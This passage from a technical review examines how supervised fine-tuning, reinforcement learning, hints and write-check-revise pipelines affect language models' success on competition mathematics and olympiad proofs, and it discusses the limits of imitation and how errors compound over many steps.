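More data made no clear difference to the hardest four problems. This is partly by definition, because Sun and colleagues put a problem in this group if existing models almost always failed it. R1 itself rarely solved these problems, so its traces were a poor guide to them. One is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The simplest method is to split the problem into cases by number of blue corners, but R1 kept trying to combine all the rotations at once. When the researchers asked it only about octagons with four blue corners, it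 could find the right count. The fine-tuned models seem to have learned R1's strategies. On medium problems, GPT-4o mini judged about half of their solutions almost identical in strategy to R1's and the rest mostly similar.

### More recent fine-tuning results

Sun and colleagues' scores come from models of early 2025. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), adapters trained on worked solutions scored 70% to 74% on 59 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, though a better starting model may account for much of the improvement.

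Those scores could be fragile. One adapter had trained many times on the same solutions, and a short round of further training on ordinary instructions lowered its score from 74% to 11%. An adapter trained only once on its solutions went from 73% to 78%. The margin of error is about 15 points, so only the fall is clearly a real change.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when the number of training updates was limited, repeating a small set of traces worked better than adding more traces. It compared small sets repeated up to 256 times with as many as 51,200 traces seen once. Sun and colleagues trained for five epochs on every dataset, so models trained on larger datasets also received more updates, and some of the benefit they attribute to data may come from longer training. A developer who repeats examples should retest the model after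 any later fine-tuning.

Choosing the traces carefully seems to matter less than adding more of them. Sun and colleagues gained about five points on the hard problems by choosing 1,000 traces on questions similar to the test questions, but they gained more by doubling the number of randomly chosen traces. The selection method in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) outperformed other methods by at most 1.7%.

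Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model, for proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The training data was about 415,000 examples of writing, checking and revising proofs, all generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They tested the model on 30 problems worth 210 points, counting only proofs that the model accepted as correct. In the first round of attempts, the score was 34 points before fine-tuning and 70 after it. With reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, it was 47. Nemotron had already been through other post-training, so the result doesn't show what supervised fine-tuning alone could do with a base model.

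### How small errors add up

A long solution usually fails if any of its steps fails. Sun and colleagues split a geometry problem from AIME 2024 into four steps and tested a model that had trained on about 1,000 traces. In eight attempts at each step, it succeeded 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. If the steps fail independently of one another, the chance of solving the whole problem is

1.00 × 1.00 × 0.875 × 0.375 = 0.328

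or 33%. The model solved it in 37.5% of its attempts.

This close match is weak evidence for the formula, because the observed rate comes from three successes in eight attempts, with a standard error of about 17 points. For two other models, the formula predicted 19% and 88%, and the observed rates were 12.5% and 75%. On another problem, a model failed one of the steps in all eight attempts but solved the whole problem once, so a measured rate of zero doesn't prove that the model can't do the step.

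In the geometry problem, the last step causes most of the failures. Raising its success rate to 87.5% would raise the predicted total to 77%. If a solution has many risky steps, training has to make all of them more reliable. With 20 steps, a success rate of 95% per step gives 36% for the whole solution, and 99% per step gives 82%.

The risk per step may also grow as a solution gets longer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave models puzzles that required reordering a list by swapping neighbours. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they estimated the chance of m correct steps in a row as

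exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

The first term is a constant risk of about 2% per step, and the second raises that risk by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The formula gives an accuracy of 77% for 10 steps, 50% for 22 and 34% for 30. The measured accuracy was 78% at 10 steps and 34% at 30, but the researchers had fitted the formula to these data.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length. Its accuracy on puzzles that needed more than 20 steps rose by only 0.9 percentage points, from about 18%. One small model and one dataset aren't enough to establish that the architecture sets a ceiling, which is how they interpret the result. In their tests, o3-mini stayed above 50% accuracy up to 31 steps and the larger o3 up to 29, so how a model has learned to reason probably matters too.

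Access to an exact solver raised the Llama model's accuracy to 78%. The solver did the searching, so this score mostly reflects how reliably the model passed the puzzle to it and copied the result. For long calculations that a program can do exactly, a tool is likely to help far more than additional traces.

### The limit on imitation

The fine-tuning loss is lowest when a model matches its demonstrators, so a model that trains perfectly on all their answers solves each problem only as often as they do. Training only on their correct answers removes that limit but leaves no examples for problems they never solved.

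Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call this the imitation bottleneck. How severe it is depends on where the demonstrations come from. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that, on a simplified reasoning task, supervised fine-tuning can leave a model needing exponentially many steps to find a solution. Fine-tuning on traces from a model trained with reinforcement learning avoids this, because those traces show how to back out of dead ends.

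**Averaging out mistakes.** A model can do better than each of its demonstrators if they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 people answer a question. Forty are right, and the other sixty are split evenly among thirty wrong answers. A model that matches them samples the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 2% of the time. Always choosing the model's most likely answer is right every time, and choosing the most common answer among enough samples is almost always right.

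Choosing the most likely answer fails when the demonstrators share a mistake. If forty people answer correctly and forty-five make the same mistake, the chosen answer is always wrong. Moshkov and colleagues encountered this problem when they used models to grade proofs. Three versions of Nemotron each graded the same proof eight times and gave it full marks all 24 times, although it contained an invalid step and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Grading it more times with the same models would probably not have exposed the error. The method also can't help with a problem that no demonstrator ever solves, because none of the answers is right.

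**Training on checked answers.** A model can also supply its own demonstrations. The developer samples many answers to each problem, keeps those that a program confirms are correct, and trains the model on them. Each round can let the model solve slightly harder problems, but a problem that the model never solves provides no training examples.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. As Cai and colleagues explain, GRPO gives each answer an advantage of

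(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where the average covers a group of answers to the same problem, and a tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero. If every answer in the group fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average. All the advantages are then 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the training.

Yu and colleagues describe one solution, which is to show the model the reference answer and have it write out reasoning that leads to it. This requires a known answer, and the model's reasoning may be faulty even though it reaches that answer.

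Cai and colleagues instead used a few traces from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked ten frontier problems and ten just beyond the model's reach, fine-tuned the model on the teacher's traces for them, and continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. A few traces can therefore take a student past its original limit, though this experiment doesn't show whether the student could exceed the teacher's limit.

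**From easy problems to hard ones.** Skills learned on solved problems may carry over to unsolved ones. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning on Qwen models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics problems from either all five difficulty levels or only the three easiest. The largest model scored 47% overall in both cases. On the hardest level, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.9% after training only on the easier problems and 12.5% after training on all five levels.

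Training on easy problems therefore helped these models as much as training on hard ones, but accuracy on the hardest level stayed low either way. This is probably because the models seldom solved hard problems during training and so had few successes to learn from. Yadav and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more from hard problems. Their experiment is evidence of some transfer from easy problems to hard ones, but only indirect evidence about supervised fine-tuning.

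### Hints, strategies and pipelines

A prompt that supplies the missing idea can let a model solve a problem it otherwise fails. In the earlier test, hints condensed from the solutions let models solve many previously unsolved AIME problems. Less specific help has a smaller effect. On Guo and colleagues' puzzles, telling models the exact length of the shortest solution raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points, and encouraging them to reason at length raised it by about one point.

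Hints given during training don't necessarily help once they are removed. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved. In five variants, the model also received the physical setup of each problem, for example through a hint or part of a teacher's derivation. This extra help changed the model's answers during training, but showed no improvement on new problems over reinforcement learning without it. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

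A pipeline uses separate prompts to write, check and revise an answer. Moshkov and colleagues cite one by Huang and Yang that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems with publicly available models. Their own pipeline for the 2026 competition worked as follows:

1. Three versions of Nemotron wrote a total of 384 proofs for each problem. They used eight prompts with different strategies, such as proving smaller results first or searching for a counterexample.
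2. Two of the versions judged every proof eight times each. A proof passed only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks.
3. If no proof passed, the models revised up to 16 of the best ones in light of the criticisms. This could continue for up to eight rounds.
4. All three versions graded the finalists another 16 times each, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

It scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The run generated 2.3 billion tokens.

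The team's tests on 30 other problems show how much a pipeline can achieve without changing the weights. When the original Nemotron did all the writing and checking, its accepted proofs were worth 34 of 210 points after one round and 145 after eight. Counting its best remaining proof for each unsolved problem brought its final score to 162. The supervised fine-tuned version finished with 165 points, and the version trained with reinforcement learning finished with 180. Repeated checking and revision therefore erased almost all of the fine-tuned version's early lead.

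Using versions with different weights still helped because they produced different proofs. Doubling the RL version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised its score from 135 to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the fine-tuned version instead, with about the same amount of compute, raised it to 159. A fine-tuned model can therefore be useful even if its average score is no higher, provided it solves different problems. The team's main tests didn't measure what the eight strategies contributed, so the pipeline's results are better evidence for checking and revision than for any particular prompt.

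A strong model may need very little prompting. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three preprints a day later because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..."). "New Math from OpenAI" (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. On the day it posted the manuscripts, OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, which Scott Aaronson discusses in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026).

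The models that Sun and colleagues tested would have achieved far less with the same prompts, so any result about the limits of prompting has to be reported with the model's name. The run also bears on the imitation limit, because nobody could have written a demonstration that solved an open problem. Training can evidently take a model beyond the problems its demonstrators had solved. But leading reasoning models also learn through reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the run how much supervised fine-tuning contributed.

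### The dispute over reinforcement learning

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared base models with versions trained by rewarding correct final answers. The trained versions scored higher with one sample per problem (pass@1), but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 samples. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

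The base models don't seem to succeed through lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than its base model at every number of samples after supervised fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This fits the imitation limit, since the traces contain solutions that the student would almost never write, and training the student to match them moves it towards its teacher's limit.

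Yang's study of 20 models trained with reinforcement learning largely supports Yue and colleagues. It splits each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting losses on problems that only the starting model solved, the third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. With tight token limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change, and the starting models could make up most of that difference with more tokens. All 20 started from models that could already reason at length, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning would add to an ordinary base model.

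*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, so its evidence doesn't rule out new ability.

Other researchers have reported that prolonged training on several subjects raises pass@k. *Steepest Paths First* suggests that such a gain could be misleading if it comes from a change in answer template. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model gave many more valid solutions with its thinking mode off, mainly because it had adopted a different template. It did not solve a wider range of problems than the original model could with thinking on. However, 100 steps are too few to establish what prolonged training can do.

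Better sampling from the base model can reproduce some of the gain from reinforcement learning, but less of it on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling, which makes likely answers likelier by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaling the results. On MATH-500, this improved three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points. On the harder AIME problems, it had no consistent advantage over always choosing the most likely next token.

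Like the Qwen Pilot Team, they had a base model use a few tokens from its trained version. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base had a pass@1 of 10.0%, and the version trained with reinforcement learning had 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%. Using the trained model's top token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions, raised the score to 18.4%.

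This mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Most of reinforcement learning's gain in pass@1 therefore doesn't require narrowing the range of solvable problems as much as the training did here. But the mixture has to run both models at every step, so it can't replace the training.
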